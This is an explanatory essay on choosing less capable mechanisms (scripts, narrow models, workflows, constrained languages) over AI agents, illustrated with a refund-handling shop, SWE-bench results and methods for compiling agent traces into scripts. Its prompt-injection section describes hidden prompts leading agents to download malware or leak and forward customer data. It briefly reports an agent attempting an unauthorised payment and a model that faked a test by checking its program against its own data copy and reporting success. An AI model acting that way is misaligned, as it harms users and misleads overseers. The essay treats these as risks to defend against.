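# Choosing the least capable mechanism that does the job: scripts, narrow models and constrained languages in place of AI agents

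## The rule of least power and the mechanisms a deployer can choose from

An organisation automating a task can usually choose how capable a mechanism to use. Ordinary code is enough for some tasks. For others, the organisation may use an AI agent, a system in which a language model decides at run time which steps to take and which tools to use. Capability minimisation is the practice of choosing less power, generality, autonomy or authority than is available to reduce risk. Computer security engineers have held versions of this idea since the 1970s and Web architects since the 1990s. Governments now apply it to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to consider the whole range of solutions for repetitive tasks. Some of these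 may carry less risk than an agent, including abolishing the process altogether.

### One task, five mechanisms

Suppose an online shop receives a few hundred refund requests a day, some through a web form and some as free-form e-mail. It could automate sorting and answering them in five ways.

A *fixed script* is ordinary code that runs the same steps every time and calls no model. The shop's script would take the order number from the form, check that the customer bought the item within the last thirty days and that the warehouse has scanned the return, and then pay the refund. Any request that fails a check goes to a clerk, and so does every free-form e-mail, because the script can't parse it.

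A *narrow model* is a model trained for a single task. Here it might be a small classifier that the shop trains on its old correspondence to give each message one of six labels, such as refund, exchange or late parcel. It outputs only the label, and a clerk or a script then handles the message.

In a *workflow*, code fixes the order of steps and calls a language model only for some of them. The model might pull the order number and the reason for the return out of an e-mail. Code then looks up the order and applies the thirty-day rule, the model drafts a reply based on the result, and code sends it.

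The shop could also restrict a language model to writing in a *constrained language*, which is designed to be unable to express some programs or actions, so that software can check what the model has written before anything runs. The shop's language might have four commands: look up an order, refund an order up to its price, ask the customer a question, and pass the case to a clerk. The model can combine these as each message requires, but it cannot write an instruction to change a customer's bank details because the language has no command for that.

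Lastly, an agent would receive the e-mail, a goal such as resolving the complaint within company policy, and access to the order database, the courier's tracking page, the mail system and the payment system. It would call a tool, read the result and choose the next call, repeating these steps until it closed the case.

The distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. Workflows run along "predefined code paths", while in agents the model directs its own process. The programmer Willison, in a short note on the guide that is also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest solution that works, and more complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. That advice does not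 settle the refund case, because they list sorting refund requests as a good use of a workflow and customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for an agent.

Mechanisms differ in how they handle requests that nobody planned for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of processing invoices when, partway through the job, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks a superior. Conventional software stops, because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal serves the task and attempt the payment, even though nobody authorised a new contract. The same adaptability is useful when the unusual case is harmless, such as a customer splitting one return across two parcels. A weaker mechanism passes such cases to a person or a stronger system,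 so it has lower coverage, which is the share of incoming cases a mechanism handles itself.

### The rule of 2006 and the reason for it

The best-known argument for weaker tools comes from the design of the Web. In *Principles of Design*, a collection of his personal notes, Web inventor Berners-Lee (1998) argued for choosing less powerful languages, though he granted that powerful ones are attractive because a programmer can do anything with them. He kept HTML, the language of Web pages, from being a programming language because he wanted different programs to do different things with a page.

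The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the Web's standards, adopted a fuller version eight years later. In *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) told Web publishers to use "the least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs". They ranked computer languages by what each can express. Plain descriptions such as HTML are at the bottom, limited logical languages such as access control lists are in the middle, and general programming languages such as Java and C are at the top. The languages at the top are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can express any computation that a computer can carry out. Because they are so powerful, one typically cannot determine what a program written in them will do without running it.

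This rests on a theorem about the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

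The same limit applies to other questions about a program's behaviour. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever pay a refund. We could then add a refund command after the last line of any program that makes no payments. The new program would pay a refund exactly when the original finishes, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. We can still tell what some individual programs will do, such as one that prints "2+2", but the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs. A designer who wants such a method has to restrict the language, for instance by removing loops with no fixed limit.

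Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn illustrated the rule with weather data. If a publisher releases the data in a simple descriptive form, other people's software can show it as a table, average it, plot it or combine it with other data. Software can likewise restyle HTML pages, index them and extract their tables of contents. A publisher could instead present the weather data attractively in a Java applet, a small program that the reader's browser downloads and runs, but a search engine could not extract the data from it or even tell that it concerns the weather. In general, the only way to find out what an applet does is to run it. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn were mainly concerned with the reuse of information, but they also saw a security benefit, because programs in simpler languages are easier to analyse, so their security problems are easier to find.

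### Limits and objections

The word "suitable" is important to the rule. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn insisted that the language must be strong enough for the problem, and warned that "clumsy efforts to patch around" one that is too limited can lead to complexity and confusion. For example, the refund script's owner could add an exception for gift cards, another for Christmas purchases, then a settings file in which one flag cancels another. After two years, the shop could have a badly designed programming language that nobody can read. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also allowed other considerations to outweigh the rule, for example when the stronger language is the established standard, or when people use it in a plain enough style that little becomes obscure.

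Less than two weeks after the document's date, Robie (2006) objected on the Consortium's mailing list that it optimised the wrong thing. He shared its goals, which he listed as simplicity, predictability, ease of analysis, reuse and security. But he argued that these properties "just happen" to go with low power in some languages, and that other low-power languages are hard to read, unpredictable and dangerous.

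Robie had a good point, and Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn partly conceded it. They noted that programs in languages like Haskell may be easier to analyse, even though Haskell and Java are equally powerful in Turing's sense, and at one place they recommended the least powerful "or most easily analyzed" variant. Power does matter for the halting problem, because no tool can tell, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether it will finish. But giving up power does not make a program readable, so a deployer who has chosen a weak mechanism still has to find out whether anyone can check it.

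The other qualification came from Mendelsohn, one of the rule's authors. In a discussion on another of the Consortium's lists, Roger Costello had paraphrased the rule as advice to choose the least powerful way to implement anything. Kevin Braun replied that the rule was meant more narrowly, as advice about publishing on the Web. "That's exactly right," wrote Mendelsohn (2012), who called the paraphrase "way too strong". He gave the example of a price list. A search engine has a decent chance of reading the list in HTML, but few will do as well if a JavaScript program assembles it when the page loads. His point was that using JavaScript often has drawbacks, not that people should avoid it, and it spread across the Web regardless.

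### What needs a fresh argument when the subject is AI

Citing the 2006 rule of least power isn't enough to make the case against AI agents, partly because its main benefit was for strangers who might reuse published information. No stranger needs to index a shop's refund process, for example. The shop cares about wrong payments, leaked data and angry customers, so the case for a weaker mechanism has to rest on those.

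The unpredictability also has a different source. A typical classifier performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each message and always finishes, so the halting problem does not apply to it. Its output is still hard to predict because it depends on a great many numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. A narrow model gives the shop a short list of possible outputs, but only testing, not reading the model, can show whether it picks the right one. The original argument holds best for the constrained language, where the checker examines the few commands the model has written and can ignore how the model arrived at them.

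Suitability also becomes a matter of degree. A descriptive language either can or cannot state tomorrow's temperature, but a refund script might settle 60 of every 100 requests and leave the rest to clerks, who cost money and make mistakes too. The fair comparison is therefore between the script plus its clerks and the agent plus whatever supervision it needs.

### Four meanings of "less capable"

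People who call an AI system more or less capable may mean any of four things. *Expressive power*, which is what Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn meant by power, is the range of programs or actions that a language lets its user write. *Generality* is the range of tasks that a mechanism can perform. *Autonomy* is the extent to which the mechanism selects its own steps, rather than having fixed code or a person select them. *Authority* is what the mechanism is permitted and able to change in the world, however simple or sophisticated it is.

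A deployer can reduce an AI system's capability, authority or autonomy without changing the other two. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks, names excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as three root causes of damage by AI systems. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's e-mail through a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker's e-mail tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The developer could prevent this with a plug-in that can only read messages, a login that grants read-only access, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every message. The first two changes reduce the assistant's authority and the third reduces its autonomy, while the model's capability stays the same.

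The four can come apart completely, as some versions of the refund system show:

| System | Expressive power | Generality | Autonomy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly script that pays approved refunds | A full programming language | One task | None; code fixes every step | Large; it moves the shop's money |
| Leading language model that drafts replies for a clerk | Free text, which nothing executes | Very wide | None; the clerk decides what to send | None |
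| The same model, confined to four refund commands | Four commands | Very wide | Some; it selects the commands | Refunds up to the price of an order |
| Agent that can only read order records | Any sequence of look-ups | Very wide | High | None to change anything, though it sees customer data |

The twenty-line script in the top row is the simplest of the four systems, but a bug in it could pay every customer twice overnight.

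In a running system the separation is less clear. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps handle security incidents at Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 his team replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5, without changing the agent's tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and messaged a second agent, which could write code, to request a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live, so no harm followed. But the permission to post chat messages had given the agent indirect access to another system's abilities, which it used only after it was given a more capable model.

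Reviewing an agent's permissions one by one misses indirect routes to access, according to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, and its reach depends partly on which other agents it can influence.

### Least privilege and least agency

Security engineers have had a rule for half a century that every program should get the least privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about an early time-sharing operating system, credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. One of Saltzer's examples shows how a language's expressive power affects a program's authority. A program in the language PL/I could access only the variables it declared, unless it used pointers, which gave it access to every data item in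 the system's innermost layer. An auditor of one component therefore had to inspect every program in that layer that used pointers. Restricting the language would have reduced both the programs' authority and the amount of code to audit.

The standard formulation of least privilege followed in 1975, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko was still showing students the original page in 2017 (*Principles*). Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question of misuse arises. They also listed *economy of mechanism*, a principle closer to the rule of least power, which is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. Their reason was that flaws in protection do not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try improper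 routes. Finding these flaws requires line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only for a small design.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls least privilege both more important and harder to achieve for AI agents, because their value lies in flexible execution and developers are tempted to give them broad sets of tools at the start. Least privilege also doesn't control how an agent uses the permissions it has. In *Excessive agency vs. least agency*, a post for the security vendor ThreatLocker, Pomaranski gives the example of an agent with permission to send e-mail, which allows it to send a user's meeting notes but also to send a different message to everyone in the address book.

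The principle of *least agency*, that a system should have no more autonomy than its task requires, is meant to fill that gap. OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications on 9 December, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports the principle as granting agents only the minimum autonomy for "safe, bounded tasks". Pomaranski adds that OWASP has in mind especially the cases where agentic behaviour adds no value. On that reading, the principle covers deciding not to use an agent at all, as well as limiting the permissions of one that is kept.

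The terms "least agency" and "least privilege" are not yet used consistently. Clinton explains least agency as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task", which could also define least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends least privilege to an agent's capabilities, with limits that change as the task evolves. The distinction between what a system may access and how freely it may act is worth keeping, whichever terms are used.

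### Prompt injection

Much of the security case against agents is based on *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing e-mail whose hidden prompt induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Such attacks have also occurred outside the laboratory. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data silently. Clinton reports that success rates keep falling as models improve but have not reached zero. He also puts the agent-specific risk near zero where a system reads nothing that an outsider could have written. A refund inbox is at the other extreme, since outsiders write all the messages in it.

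*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats least privilege as a necessary defence that must be combined with a way to keep instructions separate from data. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the corresponding principle as "No authority through data", meaning that what a system reads may inform it but can never grant it permission.

The five refund mechanisms approach that ideal to different degrees. A customer's message might contain a hidden line ordering the system to approve a refund and forward other customers' records. The fixed script uses only the order number and two dates, so the line has no effect on it. The narrow model might assign a wrong label. In the workflow, the line could corrupt the stated reason for the return or put a false promise into the reply, but it could not affect the code's check of the purchase date. The model with four commands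 might refund an order that does not qualify, up to the price of that order, but it has no command for forwarding records. The agent has a mail tool and access to the customer database, so if the injection succeeds, only the limits on those tools can keep the attacker from getting the records.

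## Deciding whether a task needs an agent

Six questions help a deployer choose among the five mechanisms. The first two are whether anyone can write the steps down and how much the inputs vary. They come first because the answers rule out mechanisms that cannot do the job. The next two are how easily someone can detect a mistake and how easily they can undo it, which determine how much freedom the deployer can allow. The last two are how often the task comes up and how quickly it changes, which mainly affect whether a simpler mechanism is worth building.

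### Six questions, in order

The choice of mechanism depends on whether someone can write the steps down in advance. One way to test this is to have the person who does the job write instructions for a temporary worker who may not ask questions. If the instructions cover every case, with conditions that a program can check, a fixed script is enough. If the order is clear but some steps involve reading or judgement, the task suits a workflow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that automates insurance approvals for clinicians this way. Its system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model makes choices only within each step. If the expert can list the permitted actions but not their order, the task suits a constrained language. An agent becomes necessary when each step depends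 on what the last one found, as when an engineer traces an outage through logs and learns from each log where to look next.

Variety in the inputs matters most when it changes the work. The shop's refund e-mails differ in wording, but if nearly all of them ask for one of a few things, a narrow model or a workflow is enough. Inputs that arrive in fixed fields need only a script. A travel company rebooking stranded customers has more reason to use an agent, because one traveller needs a new flight, another a hotel and a refund, and a third a visa extension first. A deployer can find out how much the work varies by sorting a few hundred past cases by what they required. If a few types account for most of the volume, a weaker mechanism can handle those and pass on the rest.

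The deployer should then ask how easily someone can tell that a result is wrong. Errors in software are unusually easy to detect, since a coding agent's output either compiles and passes the tests or does not. The insurance team learns of errors late, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Easy detection favours an agent because a failed attempt requires little more than a retry. Otherwise, the deployer has to pay a person to review the results or choose a mechanism that someone can check beforehand, such as a script or a program in a constrained language.

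If nobody can undo a mistake, the system should prepare the action and leave a person or strict code to carry it out. One team in the study runs an agent that investigates software incidents with read-only access and writes bug reports for engineers, so its worst error is a misleading report. Another lets its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated checks run before any change reaches the live system. A simple script that pays out money needs the same care. When errors are hard to spot and impossible to undo, as with sending legal notices, a person should make the final decision, even if an agent could draft them.

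A simpler mechanism is worth building if the task recurs often enough. A company that merges two supplier lists once, after a takeover, can give the job to an agent and check the totals. If the same job arrived every morning, a script would soon save more work than it took to write. Narrow models also suit high-volume tasks, partly because there are more past cases to train them on. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed fine-tuned an open-source model for infrastructure maintenance, where commercial models were too expensive at the volume required.

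The last question is how fast the task's environment changes. A script that reads couriers' tracking pages breaks whenever a courier redesigns its site, and with forty couriers the repairs may cost more than the script saves. A model that can read an unfamiliar page is a better choice there. A script can still handle a tax rate that changes once a year on an announced date. Agents can break too, because suppliers keep replacing the models they run on. One team had to run older models alongside newer ones because upgrades broke its agent.

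The answers often conflict. Software repair favours an agent because its steps are unpredictable and its inputs vary, and because tests and version control make many mistakes easy to find and reverse. Insurance approval also involves judgement, but its errors are discovered late, so a workflow with a human reviewer is safer. In a close case, how easily mistakes can be found and reversed should matter more than running costs, because a deployer can replace an expensive mechanism next year but may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

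### What deployers chose in 2025

Pan and colleagues collected their evidence between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six running pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main analysis uses the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

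Most of these systems had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their system runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Among the interviewed teams, 16 of 20 use workflows in which developers define the sequence of tasks beforehand. Only the team with the sandbox allows unconstrained exploration.

The teams were much less sparing with models. Seventeen of the 20 use proprietary frontier models, and they generally test the most powerful ones available and choose by results. They regard the running cost as negligible beside the wages of doctors or senior engineers. So they limit autonomy but not model strength. This combination is sensible because a stronger model should make fewer errors within a step, while the fixed sequence limits what any one error can affect. But it does not remove the problem seen with Anthropic's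 incident-response agent, where a new model found a use for an old permission.

The study also found that 83% of practitioners who had evaluated alternatives for the same job preferred the agent. But only 39% compare their system with a non-agentic baseline (existing software or people doing the work), and 26% say no meaningful baseline exists.

The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone in this group had a system in production or pilot use, so an organisation that tried an agent and went back to a script would not appear. The alternatives also included human labour, and an agent that outperforms a person might still do worse than a script. Pan and colleagues define "agent" broadly enough to include the insurance system, which follows a fixed sequence and would be a workflow under Anthropic's definition, so some respondents who preferred "agents" may have preferred workflows.

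The sample has other limits. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network at major technology companies, and they distributed the survey through social media, agent-building events and a course on agents. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Later evidence is more limited. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviewed examples from banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers in November 2026, and cautioned that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. People still make the consequential decisions in these examples. At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised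 agents to help prepare credit memos, and staff are responsible for the final analysis.

Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft, however, told Lorica that overly scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling situations their developers did not anticipate. Lyft limits its agents' authority more than their autonomy, sending sensitive fraud and safety issues to people but not prescribing every step an agent takes. A few examples cannot show how many deployers have moved in that direction since 2025.

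### Fixed pipelines against agents in software repair

Software repair offers a better record of how the choice changes over time, because researchers have scored workflows and agents on the same public tasks. The benchmark SWE-bench gives a system the code of an open-source project and a real issue from that project, usually a bug report. The system succeeds if its patch passes a hidden set of tests.

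By mid-2024 many groups were building agents for this job. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether it needed agents at all, and built a workflow with three phases:

1. To locate the fault, the model looks at the project's file tree and names suspicious files, while a text-similarity search adds others. The model then sees an outline of those files, picks out the relevant classes and functions, and finally chooses where to edit.
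2. To repair it, the model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. To select a patch, code runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that tries to reproduce the bug. It filters the patches by the results and submits the one that occurs most often among those left.

In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in the SWE-bench Lite subset (32%), at an average cost of $0.70 each. SWE-agent, in which the model chooses every action, solved 18% with GPT-4o at $2.53 each. Agentless had the best score of any open-source system, although some open-source agents were cheaper and the best closed commercial system reached 43%.

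Xia and colleagues attributed the result to the weaknesses of agents at the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns over one issue, and because models were poor at recognising misleading information, an early mistake could distort everything after it. The workflow also had weaknesses. It produced 213 tests that appeared to reproduce the bug, but only 94 correctly reported the issue as resolved when the researchers applied the real fix.

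Better models eroded the workflow's advantage. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) lists scores, apparently percentages of tasks solved, for the same models in Agentless and in two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands:

| Model | Agentless (workflow) | SWE-agent (agent) | OpenHands (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.0 | 4.2 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 42.4 | 24.8 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.2 |

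Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added about 2 points in the workflow, 13 in OpenHands and 21 in SWE-agent. The exact point at which agents overtake the workflow depends on the set-up. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports higher scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. In those results, OpenHands was already slightly ahead of Agentless, by 53.0% to 50.8%.

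Agents then improved faster than workflows. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results for SWE-bench Verified in which the scores of Anthropic's own set-ups rose from 63.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically for an Agentless-style workflow and reached 60.4%, which they reported as the best result for a workflow. That score depended on generating 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue. With one of each, the workflow solved 48.0% of issues, almost the same as the 48.6% that a version of the model retrained as an agent solved in a single attempt. Some of the apparent benefit of a fixed order therefore came from making many attempts.

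Rigid pipelines also had trouble with larger changes. Yang and colleagues note that these pipelines struggle when a repair takes several rounds of edits. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark, reports that Agentless scored low because it had difficulty editing several files, and uses SWE-agent for its main results.

Some developers responded by combining fixed workflows with agents. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) classifies 80 approaches by how much control the model had. One system with a fixed two-stage workflow and an agent inside the first stage scored 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, when the best entry of any kind scored 75.2%. No single architecture consistently performed best. *TDFlow* (2025) also keeps a fixed sequence and uses sub-agents within its steps.

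Weaker models still benefit from a fixed sequence. *Seed-Coder* (2025) found that models with about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, usually did better in Agentless than in OpenHands. It predicted that agents would overtake workflows as models improved. The right design depends on the model. In Bulut's *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved its best result, 53% of tasks solved, in an agent from the company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26% in the same agent, but 38% to 39% in Agentless and another structured system.

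Bulut also estimated how much the surrounding program matters overall. Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard appear with only one such program, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the program's. In the 35 runs where models and programs overlap enough to do so, the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability and the program for 14%, though the intervals are wide (54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the program). A deployer who cares only about the share of tasks solved will probably gain more from upgrading the model than from redesigning the workflow.

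By 2026 the simple option had become a minimal agent. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests models in mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal and which other benchmarks also use as a baseline. It needs less surrounding code than Agentless but gives the model far more autonomy. The design with the least code can therefore also be the one that constrains the model least.

Agentless appeared in July 2024, and agents using newer models had overtaken it within about a year. A deployer who prefers a workflow because agents lose track of the task should rerun the comparison on its own cases whenever a substantially better model arrives. Other reasons for preferring a workflow last longer, because a better model does not make a payment reversible or make an insurer decide sooner. Software repair also suits agents, since tests catch many of their errors, and SWE-bench scores do not measure the damage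 a failed attempt could do outside the test environment.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

A deployer might avoid deciding whether each task needs an agent by giving every task to one and trusting it to take the short route when the task is easy. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, July 2026) examines part of that idea. It opens with an agent asked to replace one e-mail icon on a home page with another. The agent could spend several minutes re-reading the project before making a two-line change.

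Yin and Feng measured such waste as a ratio:

(actual cost − minimum cost) ÷ minimum cost

The measure of effort combines time, text processed, tool calls and files opened. A ratio of 0 means no wasted effort, and a ratio of 4 means the agent used five times the effort the task required. The study used a simulator so that the minimum effort would be known exactly. Its 121 editing tasks ranged from changes in one file to changes across a whole project. The study compared hand-written procedures rather than language models. All the procedures could make the edits, but they differed in how much they read first.

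A procedure that read every file before acting solved all the tasks, with an average ratio of 12.9. A stronger baseline, which searched for relevant files and followed the links between them, also solved all the tasks, with a ratio of 1.21. Yin and Feng's method, E3, reduced the ratio to 0.55. It estimates the size of the task from the instruction and at most one quick search, makes the smallest edit that might work, and widens its search only if a check fails.

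This result depended on the check. In 18 tasks the wording sounded local but hid a dependency elsewhere, and success fell from 100% to 85% when E3 could not widen its search. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions so that the estimator's cues no longer worked, the estimator's accuracy dropped from 85% to 67%, but E3 still completed every task because the check exposed the bad estimates.

The large savings are measured against a procedure designed to be wasteful. A test with a real model found much less waste. GPT-4o made five edits to a small open-source library, repeating each edit three times under each of three sets of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only about one to four of the library's ten files. It used 18% less text with the E3 instructions than with the thorough ones, and 4% less than with a plain agent loop. It succeeded in 93% of runs with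 the E3 instructions, 80% with the thorough ones and 100% with the plain loop. These differences mean little, because there were only 15 runs for each set of instructions and the provider's usage limits caused some of the failures. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so newer agents may behave differently.

This is mild evidence that an agent can match its effort to an easy task, but the agent in the experiment didn't have the option of using a script instead. Changing the library's version number required reading about 210 tokens (word fragments) of code, but GPT-4o processed more than 4,000 under every set of instructions. For a change that recurs with each release, a one-line script would avoid that overhead.

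Delegating the choice is easiest to defend when a reliable check will catch a bad estimate. The insurance team, for one, has no such check. Even an agent that correctly recognises a task as simple keeps all its permissions while doing it, and may pick a tool with more privileges than the task needs.

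## Turning repeated agent work into fixed scripts

A deployer can use an agent for a new kind of task until the agent's steps follow a consistent pattern, then replace it with code. Several groups published methods for doing this in 2026. Most of the methods record what the agent did, identify which steps mattered, replace the details of the case with parameters and test the resulting code. The more careful methods hand over the task in stages and return it to the agent when the code fails.

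### From a recorded run to working code

Suppose the shop's agent keeps receiving e-mails about parcels that arrived damaged. It usually finds the order, opens the courier's tracking page, sees that the courier recorded the damage, refunds the price and writes to the customer. The shop now wants code to do this.

Turning repeated agent work into a fixed script requires a record of each run, called a *trace*, that lists every tool call with its arguments and, ideally, its result. The agent's own account of its reasoning is a weaker basis for the script. *EchoPath* (2026), a system for agents that operate desktop software, records the actions that reach the desktop because agents' internal logs are too unstable to replay. It keeps failed runs for diagnosis but does not reuse them by default.

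The next job is to separate the steps the task requires from the ones the agent happened to take. Agents retry failed calls, read documentation and look up facts they never use. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, examined 56 recurring scenarios in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In the median scenario, documentation look-ups and exact repeats made up 51% of the calls, although some of the repeats may have been useful checks that a change had worked. Their method compares the calls' arguments to identify which calls belong in the script. If the agent searches for one customer under three spellings until one works, the script needs only the last search. If the agent searches for three different products, the script needs all three searches. If only the page number changes, the script needs a loop.

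The order of calls is poor evidence that one depends on another. In a set of travel-booking dialogues, El Yadouni and Li found that the second call depended on the first in only 58% of consecutive pairs. A rule that also checked the arguments, linking two calls only when the second used a value the first had probably produced, was right 93% of the time.

Branch conditions are harder to recover, because a trace shows which path the agent took but seldom why. In one payment task, two runs found the recipient in the payment app's friend list and a third used the phone's contacts. Nothing in the traces explained the choice, so the compiled workflow left it to a model. In another task, the traces did not show whether to add songs to a playlist or remove them, and the compiler produced no program. The shop could run into the same problem, since traces of twenty small refunds for damaged parcels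 would not reveal that a manager has to approve large ones.

Replacing case details with parameters carries a similar risk, because a detail that varies between cases can look fixed. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, had a model write programs from different numbers of traces. With one trace, a program for changing phone alarms handled 4 of 10 new cases and one for removing old songs handled 2 of 10. With three traces, both handled all 10. A single trace of someone moving an alarm earlier does not show that other users will want theirs later. Three traces may not be enough elsewhere, because every instruction in the test cases also appeared among the traces. Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026), in *FlashScript*, found that programs written from one run alone failed on some unseen cases, while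 programs written from the request's general wording, with blanks for the values, did not. A deployer who knows what varies should therefore specify it instead of relying on the traces to include it.

Tests have to check the actual result, because a program can finish every step without achieving its goal. Li (2026), in *PreAct*, describes a program that fills in a phone's contact form and presses "Save" but creates no contact, because the name never reached its field. Li's system resets the phone, runs each new program from the start and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms the result. With this check, the system solved about two more tasks on each of three benchmarks. Without it, faulty programs piled up and performance fell with repetition. The evaluator also has to be independent of the program. In one of García-Carrasco and colleagues' early experiments, the model built its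 own copy of the data in the traces, ran its program against the copy and reported success.

A recorded run can reach the right answer by following the wrong rule. One task in Sabouri and colleagues' study required comparing the percentage growth of a metric, but the recorded run compared sums, which happened to give the same answer, so the grader accepted it. Written instructions based on that run repeated the mistake, and an agent following them scored 67% on that type of task, against 87% for an agent with no instructions. The error became apparent when the researchers had a model plan a program from both the run and the wording of the request. Good tests therefore include cases where a plausible wrong rule would give a different answer from the right one.

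### The Azure network

The fullest account of this process in production comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. A new kind of incident goes to an agent, which can read whatever it needs within a set scope but must get a person's approval before changing anything. Once the system has verified a repair, it extracts a template from the trace, including the points where a person must approve. The template then has to earn two promotions. The first turns it into a hybrid, a workflow in which code fixes the actions and a model only interprets, classifies or summarises. The second removes the model. These are the default requirements:

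| Promotion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid | At least 10 successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs; no safety violations; no recent human overrides; all automatically generated tests passed |
| Hybrid to fixed script | At least 50 successful hybrid runs; model classifications at least 99% consistent; rules that cover every variation seen in the inputs; all tests passed without the model; human review of the logic |

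In the shop, code would take over the look-ups and the payment after about ten damaged-parcel cases, and a model would only judge whether the tracking page reports damage. If the courier always used the same four phrases, a list of them could replace the model after fifty more cases. The record is tied to one type of incident and action, so installing a stronger model does not give the system more freedom.

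García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The same calculation gives about 94% for fifty successes in fifty runs. A script with a 94% success rate would still mishandle about 60 of every 1,000 incidents, so the second promotion depends heavily on the tests and the human reviewer.

Over eight months, fixed scripts went from none of the runs to about 45%, with hybrids making up roughly 30% and agents the remaining 25%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, which implies that total spending on agents fell by about 40% or more. The change in the mix of runs is enough to explain the saving. Malik estimates that an agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a hybrid run about a tenth of that, while a script uses none. If a quarter of incidents cost the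 full amount and 30% cost a tenth of it, the average cost is 28% of the original. By this estimate, agents account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining cost, so making hybrids cheaper would save little.

The system also moves a task back to an earlier stage automatically after a failed run, a safety violation or a failed test. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the script that read it failed. The system returned the task to the hybrid stage, where a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

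### Whether promotion makes the system safer

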